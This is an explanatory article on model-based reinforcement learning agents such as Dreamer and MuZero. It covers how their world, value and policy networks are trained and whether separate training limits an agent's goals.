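# Model-based reinforcement learning agents with separately trained world, value and policy networks

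## Reinforcement learning, learned world models and the question about AI services

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. The system that acts is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Some agents consist of one network that turns sensor readings into actions. Others, including Dreamer and MuZero, use one part to predict what will happen next, another to estimate how promising a situation is, and another to pick the action.

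### The loop and the score

A household robot might have to fetch a cup from a kitchen shelf and put it on a table in the next room. At each step the robot receives an observation (a camera image and the angles of its joints) and chooses an action, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. The environment changes in response, and the robot receives the next observation along with a reward, which is a number. For this robot, the reward is 1 on the step when the cup reaches the table and 0 on every other step.

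*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), by the company World Labs, describes the same loop and separates the state, a complete description of the world at one moment, from the observation, the agent's partial view of it. If the cup is behind a cereal box, its position is part of the state but does not appear in the camera image. Most agents therefore act on an internal summary of what they have observed so far, which researchers often also call a state.

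Rolling towards the kitchen earns nothing by itself, so the agent needs a target that reaches beyond the next reward. That target is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and the direct route to the table takes 15 steps, the return from the start is 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. A 17-step detour round the sofa gives 0.84. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses these same figures to show why discounting makes an agent favour faster routes, even when the reward itself doesn't include speed. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another until the cup is one step from the table.

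Another interpretation of γ is the probability that the interaction continues after each step. The agent can then expect about 1/(1 − γ) steps. This number is its effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still noticeably affect the return. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. With γ = 0.95, it is 20 steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. If that robot needed fifteen seconds to deliver the cup, the delivery would add less than a thousandth of its reward to the return at the start.

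The policy, or actor, is the network that maps a situation to an action. The value function, or critic, estimates the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. With the cup in the gripper and five steps to go, the situation is worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, under a reliable policy. If the robot drops the cup half the time on the way, and a drop ends the attempt, the same situation is worth about 0.48. The value therefore depends on both the situation and the policy, and it changes as the policy improves.

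The critic can learn before the cup ever reaches the table. Say it currently gives 0.60 to the robot's position in front of the shelf. The robot closes its gripper, receives a reward of 0, and ends up in a situation to which the critic gives 0.95. A better estimate for the earlier position is now 0 + 0.99 × 0.95, about 0.94. The standard rule, temporal-difference learning, moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

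V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier situation, s′ is the later one, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1, the estimate goes from 0.60 to about 0.63. Using the critic's own estimate in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping. The gap in the brackets, here +0.34, can also train the actor. Closing the gripper turned out better than the critic had estimated, so training makes that action more likely in that situation. Agents that learn both networks are called actor-critic agents.

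### What a world model adds

An agent can do everything described so far without predicting what the kitchen will look like a second from now. Such an agent is model-free, meaning it learns a policy, a value function or both directly from experience. A model-based agent also has a world model, which predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and an action. If the robot's open gripper is around the cup and the action is "close", the world model might predict a 90% chance that the cup ends up in the gripper and a 10% chance that it ends up on the floor. The reward predictor estimates the reward of each predicted state. Without it, the model's predictions would not rank a delivered cup above a smashed one.

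The term "world model" is now used much more broadly than this. World Labs lists video generators, simulators and systems that output robot actions among the things called world models, and traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that minds reason with small-scale models of reality. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *World Models* that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often define the term narrowly, as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. This narrow definition is the relevant one for Dreamer and related agents.

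The usual reason for adding a world model is that real experience is hard to collect in large amounts. Murphy points out that strong model-free agents needed millions of frames of Atari games, or many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes, and that OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A household robot cannot practise for that long in the real world. A world model lets the agent learn more from each real attempt, but only where the predictions are good. If the robot has never been near the top shelf, its world model has no data about it, and a policy that relies on those predictions can learn the wrong thing. Designers therefore usually alternate between collecting data and training. The agent acts, the new data improve the world model, the world model improves the policy, and the agent uses the better policy to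 collect different data.

The line between model-based and model-free agents is less sharp than the names suggest, because "model-free" describes what the designers built, and training may still produce something like a world model inside the agent. Murphy cites a theoretical result that an agent able to learn any multi-step goal-reaching task must implicitly be learning a world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for planning in agents whose designers gave them no explicit world model.

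### Planning at the moment of action

An agent can consult its world model each time it has to act, which researchers call decision-time planning. When a bowl blocks the cup on the shelf, the robot runs candidate sequences of actions through the world model before it moves, such as reaching over the bowl, reaching round it or lifting it away first. The reward predictor scores each predicted step, and the critic can score the last predicted state to estimate the rewards that would follow it. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new observation and plans again. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names MuZero and PlaNet as notable examples of this approach.

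The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With four possible actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, even if every action has only one possible outcome. Practical planners therefore consider only a sample of them. PlaNet draws a batch of action sequences, keeps the best and draws new ones close to those. MuZero uses tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and concentrates on the branches that look promising.

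Some planners save further computation by fixing a whole sequence of actions in advance, without allowing for what the agent will observe as it acts. Murphy gives a small example where this fails. The agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going up first leads with equal chance to one of two places. The right second move is up in one place and down in the other, and it earns a reward of 30, while the wrong move earns nothing. Any fixed plan that starts with "up" is therefore worth 15 on average. Going down first earns a certain 20, so the planner goes down. An agent that took into account that it would see where it landed before choosing its second move would go up and earn 30 every time. Replanning after each step often corrects this kind of mistake, but not in this example, because the first move has already ruled out the better branch.

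How well this kind of planning works on real tasks depends on how far ahead the model can predict accurately. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests of the world model V-JEPA 2.1 on sixteen robot tasks, with twenty episodes each. The tasks took 16 to 53 control steps, but the model could reliably distinguish an expert's actions from random ones only five to ten steps ahead. When the planner received only the first observation and then relied on its own predictions, it rarely completed a task. Letting it observe the real outcome after each step helped a little, and giving it nearby subgoals helped most. The planner steered towards an image of the finished task or of a subgoal rather than using a learned reward predictor and critic, so the figures do not transfer directly to MuZero or Dreamer.

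### Training in imagination

The alternative is to use the world model beforehand, to train the policy. Training starts from a situation the robot has met before, such as standing in front of the shelf, and lets the current policy act inside the world model for a number of steps without moving the robot. The reward predictor and the critic score the predicted trajectory, and the actor and critic learn from it much as they would from a real one. After many rounds, the robot goes back to the kitchen, and its actor picks each action directly, with no search. This is called background planning, and the version in which the actor and critic learn on trajectories from the world model instead of the real environment is called imagination training. Unlike in the first method, "no planning intervenes between perception and action", as the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning,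 Planning, and Reacting* puts it.

Richard Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* shows how much the practice can help an agent learn a maze. The maze was a grid of 6 by 9 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, much like the reward for the cup. For every real step, the agent also took a fixed number of hypothetical steps in its learned world model: 0, 10 or 100. Without hypothetical steps, the agent learned only one more move on each trip, counting back from the goal, because bootstrapping passes value back one square at a time. With 100 hypothetical steps, it had learned moves almost all the way back to the start by the end of the second trip, and by the fourth it generally took the shortest path. Sutton acknowledges that the maze was tiny and that the agent stored its knowledge in tables, but later agents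 use the same mechanism with neural networks.

A policy learned in advance can also become outdated when the environment changes. In a second experiment, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The agent with a separate policy and evaluation function (his term for the critic) earned almost nothing for the remaining 2,000 steps. Two variants that stored a single table of action values found the new route after about 800 of those steps. Both designs trained on hypothetical experience, so imagination training alone probably does not explain the failure.

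The choice between the two methods also affects which part of the agent holds the objective. Murphy explains that if an agent plans at the moment of action, engineers can train its world model on data without rewards and then have it plan for whatever reward function they like. The robot that fetched cups can fetch plates once someone changes the reward, provided the world model covers plates. An actor that has trained in imagination to fetch cups needs more training before it can fetch plates, but it responds much faster. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared the two methods for settings that demand quick responses. It found that background planning did better in the classical versions, while planning at the moment of action did as well or better in modern ones. An agent can also combine the two methods.

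### From Dyna to Dreamer, and the question

Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's World Models came out in 2018, PlaNet and MuZero in 2019, and versions of Dreamer between 2019 and 2025.

Sutton's Dyna already had the structure that makes these agents interesting for AI safety. Its evaluation function, policy and world model each had a separate learning process, but the task of the whole system was to maximise long-run reward. Some people, most prominently Eric Drexler, expect advanced AI made of specialised parts to behave like a set of limited services. By a service, Drexler means roughly a system that performs a given task within bounds and has nothing to gain beyond it. Dreamer and MuZero are also made of specialised parts, but each is trained as a whole to maximise a single score. Does the division into parts limit what the whole agent pursues, or how far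 ahead it pursues it?

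## Separate losses: how Dreamer trains its world model, critic and actor

Dreamer is a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have published since 2019. The third version, DreamerV3, learns by imagination training and consists of three networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. Each network has its own loss, a number that measures how badly it performs its task. Training computes the gradient of that loss, which shows how to change each of the network's parameters to reduce it, and adjusts them slightly. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues wrote in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) that the three networks train at the same time "without sharing gradients". On that description, each loss changes only its own network. The current version fits this description except for one part of how the critic trains.

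DreamerV3 stores its experience in a replay buffer. For each update, it draws 16 sequences of 64 steps from the buffer and trains the world model on them. The actor and the critic then train on imagined trajectories, which the world model generates. Hafner and colleagues calculate in the 2024 revision of the preprint that DreamerV3 makes one update for every 128 steps of play on Atari games, or about 1.5 million updates over 200 million steps.

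### The parts of the world model

The world model has six parts, which work with a model state, s, made up of a memory, h, and a code, z. The memory carries information from one step to the next, and the code describes the current step as a set of discrete values.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | previous memory, code and action | new memory h |
| Encoder | memory h and current observation x | code z |
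| Dynamics predictor | memory h only | predicted code z |
| Reward predictor | h and z | predicted reward |
| Continuation predictor | h and z | probability that the episode goes on |
| Decoder | h and z | reconstruction of the observation |

For the household robot in the earlier example, the code might record that the gripper is open and the shelf is straight ahead. The memory might hold the fact that a cup is behind the cereal box, where the camera can't currently see it.

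The encoder and the dynamics predictor both produce a code for the same moment, but only the encoder receives the camera image. While the robot moves through the real kitchen, the encoder supplies the code. In imagination there is no camera image, so the dynamics predictor supplies the code instead. At each imagined step, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor draws a code, and the reward predictor predicts the reward.

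The decoder plays no part in this loop. During training, it forces the code to contain enough information to redraw the image. Researchers also use it to see what the world model predicts. For example, given five images of a maze and the actions that followed, DreamerV3 generated the next 45 frames.

### What the world model's losses change

The prediction loss covers everything the world model should be able to read off its own state:

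prediction loss = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

Here x is the observation, r is the reward, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Each term is small when the world model gave a high probability to what happened. The loss trains the decoder, the reward predictor and the continuation predictor. Its gradient also passes back through h and z, which trains the sequence model and the encoder. It does not train the dynamics predictor, because on stored sequences the code z comes from the encoder.

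Reward therefore helps shape the world model. A cup resting on the table and a cup held a centimetre above it look almost the same to the camera, so learning to reconstruct the image does little to make the encoder distinguish them. But the reward is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so an encoder that confuses the two causes large errors in the reward predictor, and training pushes it to record the difference. Hafner and colleagues tested how strong this influence is compared with that of reconstruction.

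The other two losses bring the encoder and the dynamics predictor into agreement. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another and is zero when the two are the same. With q for the encoder's distribution over codes, p for the dynamics predictor's, and sg for a stop-gradient, they are:

dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

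The dynamics and representation losses have the same value and differ only in where the stop-gradient sits. The dynamics loss holds the encoder's output fixed and trains the dynamics predictor and the sequence model to move towards it. The representation loss holds the dynamics predictor's output fixed and trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, the Nature version) gives the dynamics loss a weight of 1 and the representation loss a weight of 0.1, so the predictor adjusts more than the encoder. Some pressure on the encoder is still useful because easily predicted codes allow a simpler and faster dynamics predictor.

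Too much pressure to be predictable could make the encoder useless, though, because it could give every image the same code. The max(1, …) guards against this by switching off both losses when the divergence is below 1 nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. As a simplified example, suppose the code is a single choice between "cup in gripper" and "cup on floor", and the dynamics predictor gives "cup in gripper" a probability of 90%. If the camera then shows the cup in the gripper and the encoder gives that 99%, the divergence is about 0.07 nats, and neither loss has any effect. If the camera shows the cup on the floor and the encoder gives that 99%, the divergence is about 2.2 nats, and both losses take effect.

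These stop-gradients act within the world model and are unrelated to its separation from the actor and critic. They only partly isolate the encoder from the dynamics predictor, because earlier codes feed into the memory that the dynamics predictor uses, and DreamerV3 passes gradients through the step that samples the codes. An error in predicting the current code can therefore still train the encoder through the codes it produced for earlier images.

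### The critic and the λ-return

Imagined trajectories start from states in the replay buffer and run for 15 steps. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so most of the weight in the return falls on rewards beyond the imagined trajectory. The critic has to estimate those rewards through bootstrapping.

How far should the agent trust the imagined rewards, and how far the critic? DreamerV3 blends the two in a quantity called the λ-return (lambda-return). Working backwards from the last imagined state, it sets

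R(t) = r(t) + γ c(t) [(1 − λ) v(t+1) + λ R(t+1)], with R(T) = v(T)

where v is the critic's estimate, T is the last state, and c makes everything after a predicted end of the episode count for nothing. With λ at 0, each return would rely on the critic's estimate for the very next state. With λ at 1, it would use all the imagined rewards and consult the critic only at the end. DreamerV3 uses 0.95. (The Nature article prints v(t) where this formula has v(t+1). The 2023 preprint has the next state's value, as is usual for λ-returns.)

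Suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 0.95, and the robot earns 20 points for delivering the cup. It imagines three successive states: standing in front of the shelf, having its gripper around the cup, and holding the cup. The critic values them at 6, 8 and 10. The imagined trajectory ends well before the robot reaches the table, so none of its steps earns a reward.

- The last state's return is the critic's own estimate, 10.
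- The middle state's return is 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10) = 9.
- The first state's return is 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 9) = 8.055.

The advantage is the return minus the critic's estimate, which for the first action is 8.055 − 6 = 2.055. The robot received no reward in these steps, real or imagined, so the entire advantage comes from the critic's estimates of reward after these steps. The advantage would be only 1.2 at λ = 0 and 2.1 at λ = 1, where the final value of 10 would count in full.

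The critic gave the first state only 6, even though it led to a state worth 10 two steps later, because the 6 is an average over everything the current actor might do in front of the shelf, including rolling off towards the sofa. This time the actor reached for the cup, which was better than its average. The gap could also arise because the critic is out of date or the 10 is wrong. The calculation gives the same advantage in all three cases.

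The critic's loss is −ln p(R | s), the negative log of the probability the critic gave to the λ-return. The critic outputs a distribution over possible returns, and its estimate v is the average of that distribution. This suits a task like delivering the cup, where the robot either succeeds or drops it and the average return never occurs. The distribution assigns probabilities to fixed bins, which are further apart for larger returns. If two neighbouring bins were at 8 and 9, the target of 8.055 would become a weight of 0.945 on the first and 0.055 on the second. The size of the gradient then depends on these weights and not on whether a task's rewards are in the ones or the thousands, which helps DreamerV3 run on more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

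A stop-gradient keeps the λ-return target fixed during each update. Without it, the critic could reduce its error in the example by lowering its estimate for the last state from 10 instead of raising its estimate for the first state from 6. The targets still change between updates because they depend on the critic's estimates. DreamerV3 steadies them by also training the critic to stay close to a slowly updated average of its past parameters.

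On imagined trajectories, this loss changes only the critic. But DreamerV3 also trains the critic on stored real sequences, with a weight of 0.3, to improve its estimates where rewards are hard to predict. According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation of a separate implementation, the model states in this second calculation can stay connected to the network that produced them, which lets the gradient pass through the critic and change the world model's representation. The Nature article also suggests that value gradients normally shape the representation, because it describes an experiment that stops them from doing so, and the sentence that once ended in "without sharing gradients" no longer includes those words. So in the current DreamerV3, the world model's representation depends partly on what helps the critic predict the return.

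### The actor

The actor's loss at each imagined step is

actor loss = −sg[(R − v) / max(1, S)] × ln π(a | s) − η H

where π(a | s) is the probability that the actor gave to the action it took, H is the entropy of its choice (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions), and S measures how widely returns vary. Lowering this loss makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This is a policy gradient, in a version called Reinforce.

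S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. If that gap were 4, dividing by it would shrink the robot's advantage of 2.055 to about 0.51. If the gap is below 1, the agent leaves the advantage unchanged, so it doesn't inflate tiny and possibly meaningless differences when it has barely found any reward.

The entropy term gives the actor a small bonus for varying its actions, with a weight η of 0.0003. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is about 1.39, so the bonus is roughly 0.0004, compared with 0.51 for the scaled advantage. The bonus therefore hardly matters once the actor finds an action that clearly raises the return, but it keeps the actor trying different actions before then, when all advantages are close to zero.

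The stop-gradient in the actor's loss treats the advantage as a constant, so the actor can't lower its loss by making the critic underestimate the first state or making the reward predictor predict higher rewards. The PyTorch implementation also blocks gradients from flowing from the imagined trajectories back to the stored states they start from, so the actor's loss doesn't change the encoder. The actor still affects the world model indirectly, through the experience it collects.

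When the robot acts in the real kitchen, the encoder and sequence model update the model state, and the actor samples an action from its distribution, "without lookahead" as Hafner and colleagues put it. The robot does not use the dynamics predictor, reward predictor, decoder or critic at this stage. Deleting them would not change how it fetches cups, but it could no longer train in imagination.

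### How much reward shapes the world model

To find out which signals the world model depends on, Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In one, reward and value prediction gradients could not shape the model state, and in the other, reconstruction gradients could not. DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. According to the 2024 preprint, reward and value gradients further improved performance on some of the tasks. Most earlier agents, including MuZero, relied mainly on predicting rewards and values.

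This is good evidence that a world model can get most of its useful content from a loss that doesn't mention the task. It's weaker evidence that the world model is independent of the task. The reward predictor and critic still learned in the version without their gradients, but from a state that had not been adapted to them. The experience also still came from an actor that was pursuing reward. If a robot trains to fetch cups, its replay buffer will fill with images of shelves and cups, and a world model that learns only by reconstructing those images will learn a lot about shelves and cups but little about the garden.

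Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, call reconstruction essential to Dreamer's performance but note that it requires the world model to represent irrelevant detail, and that Dreamer sometimes misses crucial objects when the image contains distractions. If kitchen wallpaper fills half the camera image and the cup's handle only a few dozen pixels, a decoder can redraw the wallpaper perfectly, omit the handle, and still have a low loss.

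Two agents from 2026 keep most of DreamerV3 but drop the decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) compares the model state with the features that the encoder extracts from the image. Its loss is small when each feature of the state correlates strongly with the matching encoder feature and weakly with the others. Requiring strong correlation between matching features ties the state to the image, while keeping the other correlations weak prevents the easy solution in which all the features carry the same information.

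R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 simulated control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and trained 1.59 times as fast. It did considerably better on a new set of tasks in which Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects, in one case to a third of the usual size. They designed these tasks to expose the weakness of reconstruction, so the results show that the weakness is real but not how often it matters in practice.

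Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, use a similar loss, but their agent, NE-Dreamer, predicts the features of the next image from the history so far, with a stop-gradient on the target. On four tasks that require the agent to remember what it saw in other rooms, NE-Dreamer clearly outperformed both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when NE-Dreamer had to match the current image's features instead. On standard control tasks, it did about as well as DreamerV3. All of these models had 12 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's default of 200 million, so it isn't clear that the advantage holds at larger sizes.

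Both agents keep the memory and code, the reward and continuation predictors, and the actor and critic that train in imagination. Morihira and colleagues left the actor-critic training unchanged so that any difference in results would come from the world model. They could do this because the actor and critic only need a state as input and a way to predict the states that follow. This also suggests that DreamerV3 depended on reconstruction because it needed some rich signal about the observations, and that reconstructing pixels is only one way to provide it.

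### Dreamer 4: one network, separate phases

Dreamer 4 changes this arrangement by building most of the agent around a single transformer, the type of network behind large language models (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). A transformer processes a sequence of items called tokens and uses an operation called attention to let each token draw information from others. The policy, reward predictor and critic are small output layers, or heads, on this shared network. Dreamer 4 trains in three phases, learning entirely from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, and never acts in the game during training.

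During world model pretraining, a separate network, the tokenizer, first learns to compress and reconstruct video frames. The transformer then learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Neither loss contains a reward or a task. The actions are needed for only a fraction of the video. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% of the gain in image accuracy that it got with actions for all of them.

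For agent finetuning, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap then add agent tokens that specify which of 20 tasks to perform. The policy head learns to imitate the human players' actions, and the reward head learns to predict whether the task succeeds. They keep the video prediction loss so that the transformer retains what it learned in pretraining.

The agent tokens can attend to the frames and actions, but not the reverse. This restriction is meant to avoid causal confusion, in which a model treats something that merely accompanies an outcome as its cause. If nearly every recording labeled "fetch the cup" ended with a cup on the table, a world model with access to the label might learn to predict a cup on the table whatever the robot did. A policy trained inside it could then do nothing and still be predicted to succeed. With one-way attention, the task can affect the predicted future only through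 the actions that the policy chooses. For a similar reason, the video prediction loss in this phase uses only an unselected sample of recordings. Half of the training data consists of sequences chosen because someone completed a task, and learning the world's dynamics from those would make the predictions too optimistic.

One-way attention prevents the world model from using the current task in its predictions, but the policy and reward losses still change the transformer's parameters in this phase. The pretrained world model therefore adapts somewhat to the tasks.

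Dreamer 4's last phase, imagination training, updates only the policy head and a new value head, which serves as the critic. The frozen transformer generates imagined trajectories, the reward head scores them, and the value head learns from λ-returns with the same discount factor as DreamerV3, 0.997.

Unlike DreamerV3's, the policy loss uses only the sign of the advantage. The robot's advantage of 2.055 would count as much as one of 0.01, so tasks with large returns don't dominate tasks with small ones. Another term penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, made before this phase began, so the agent can improve on the human players but is discouraged from behaving very differently from them.

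Dreamer 4 is less modular than DreamerV3 in that a single transformer serves prediction, policy, reward and value, but it separates training more strictly. DreamerV3's world model keeps changing while the actor trains, partly in response to reward, whereas reinforcement learning in Dreamer 4 leaves the world model unchanged. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap chose this largely to save computation. They report that training the whole transformer in the last phase brings small additional benefits, but requires keeping the losses for video prediction, reward and the original policy to preserve what those parts of the network do.

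## Degrees of separation: MuZero's joint loss and what separately trained can mean

MuZero has distinct functions for predicting what will happen and for evaluating it, but a single loss trains all of its parameters together. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues chose this deliberately. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), they considered the separation of representation, model and planning a weakness of earlier agents, because such an agent can't adapt its representation or its model to what planning needs.

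### Three functions and a search

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched through possible moves in Go, chess and shogi with a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned model, so it can also play Atari games, whose rules nobody gives it. It consists of three functions:

representation: s⁰ = h(past observations)

dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

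The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a hidden state, s⁰. For Atari games, its input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. So h and g together are the world model, g includes the reward predictor, and f contains both the actor and the critic.

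MuZero has no decoder, and its hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state's "sole purpose is to accurately predict relevant, future quantities", meaning rewards, values and policies. The model also doesn't need to detect the end of a game. A search can continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

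Before each real action, MuZero builds a search tree starting from s⁰. It runs 50 simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in board games. Each simulation moves down the tree by repeatedly taking the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average return the search has found for action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability the policy gives the action, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all actions at that point, and c is about 1.25. The second term is larger for actions with a higher P(a), but it shrinks each time the search tries them.

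Suppose a bowl blocks the household robot's way to the cup. The robot can reach over the bowl, reach round it or lift it away, and the policy gives these actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After 16 simulations, the search has tried them 10, 5 and 1 times, with average returns of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Their scores are about 0.77, 0.85 and 1.15, so the next simulation lifts the bowl, even though the policy gave that action the lowest probability.

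When a simulation takes an action that is not yet in the tree, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and f predicts that state's value and policy. The search then updates the average return of every action on the path. If the new state is two steps from the start and has a value of 0.95, and there is no reward along the path, it contributes 0.99² × 0.95, or about 0.93, to the first action's average before rescaling.

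After 50 simulations, the search might have tried the three actions 12, 8 and 30 times. MuZero chooses its real action at random in proportion to these counts, so it would have a 60% chance of lifting the bowl. Later in training, Schrittwieser and colleagues make MuZero favour the most-tried action more strongly.

### One loss for everything

To train the three functions, MuZero draws a stored sequence of real play. It gives h the observations up to the first step, then has g predict the next five steps from the actions the agent really took, without seeing any later observations. At each step, it compares the outputs with these targets:

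| Output | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the agent really received |
| Value | In Atari games, the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of the return after them; in board games, the final result |
| Policy | The share of simulations in which the search tried each action |

If the robot receives no reward in the next ten steps, and the search after the tenth step estimates a return of 0.96, the value target is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.96, or about 0.87. MuZero bootstraps, as DreamerV3 does, but from the result of a search instead of the critic's direct estimate.

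The loss adds up all the errors:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the current step and the five predicted steps. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, penalizes large values in θ, the combined parameters of h, g and f.

If f gives too low a value to a state three steps ahead, the gradient passes back through f, the three applications of g, and then h, and updates all three functions. An error in the value estimate therefore changes the world model, as does an error in the policy. Reward errors change g and h but not f, because g predicts the reward. MuZero treats the targets as fixed but has no stop-gradient between the functions. In DreamerV3, by contrast, the actor's loss does not change the world model.

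MuZero's parts are not trained separately, although it has three functions and three kinds of error. The hidden state that h produces and the next hidden state that g predicts have no targets of their own. They improve only because better hidden states make the predicted rewards, values and policies more accurate.

The policy and the search also improve each other. In the bowl example, the search started with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and ended with shares of 24%, 16% and 60%. Training moves the policy towards those shares. The next time the robot encounters a bowl, the search will start with a policy that favours lifting it, and can spend more of its simulations on what to do afterwards. It may then find something better still, which becomes the next target. Real rewards keep this loop from drifting away from what happens in the environment, because they are the targets for g and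 form part of the value targets for f.

Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how search and policy improve each other in the Atari game Ms. Pacman. Throughout training, MuZero scored higher with search than with the policy alone, so the policy could still improve by learning from the search. Even an agent with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight possible actions, learned an effective policy. By the end of training, MuZero played well across the Atari games with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy, so the policy had learned much of what the search could find. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Atari.

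MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42 of 57 Atari games. These results show that joint training works, but Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test a version of MuZero with separate losses, so it is unclear whether joint training works better than separate training.

### Value equivalence: what the model has to get right

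A world model that exists only for planning can be wrong about anything that makes no difference to the plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a precise form. They start from the Bellman update, which is the average of the target that temporal-difference learning uses:

(T v)(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)] when the agent follows policy π

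Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. If a model is value equivalent to the real environment, a planner that uses only those policies and functions will get correct results from it.

When the robot's open gripper is around the cup, closing it succeeds 90% of the time and leads to a situation worth 0.95. Otherwise the cup falls, which is worth 0. The correct update is 0.99 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0), or about 0.85. A model that predicts, with certainty, a single state worth 0.855 produces the same number. MuZero's dynamics function works this way. It always predicts one next state, which doesn't have to match any real situation. Such a model is fine for planning a delivery, but it can't show how often the robot drops cups, because it never predicts a fall.

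Adding requirements rules out models like this. If the set of functions also included one that counts broken cups, the model with one certain outcome would give the wrong update. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only a perfect model is left. For example, a model of ten situations and four actions has 360 free transition probabilities. By their formula, four sufficiently different policies and five independent functions leave at most 200 dimensions free, and ten functions leave none.

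They also compared this approach with the usual one of predicting the next state as accurately as possible. They collected data with random actions in three small tasks, including navigating a grid of four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They fitted models of limited size by both methods and trained a policy on each. The policies from the value-equivalent models generally did better in the real environment. In the two tasks where the researchers used true value functions, the advantage was greatest when the models were most restricted. When a model is too small to represent everything, it helps to use its capacity for what affects value.

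*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement further, so that a model only has to give the right value function for each policy. Even when this covers every possible policy, many different models qualify, and planning with any of them leads to an optimal policy in the real environment. Details that don't affect reward, such as the colour of the kitchen wallpaper, can change at random in such a model without harming planning. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss reduces an upper bound on the model's error by this standard.

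However, the guarantee holds only if the model gives the right values for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation. Any policy left out might be the only optimal one. MuZero learns from its own play, which covers only a small part of what an agent could do.

### How well MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far MuZero's model meets this standard. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, although their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for that game. They saved each agent at several points in training and compared the rewards its model predicted with the rewards the environment gave for the same actions.

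The predictions for the agent's own policy were very accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew with each further step, even within the ten steps (five in Breakout) over which training had unrolled the model. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

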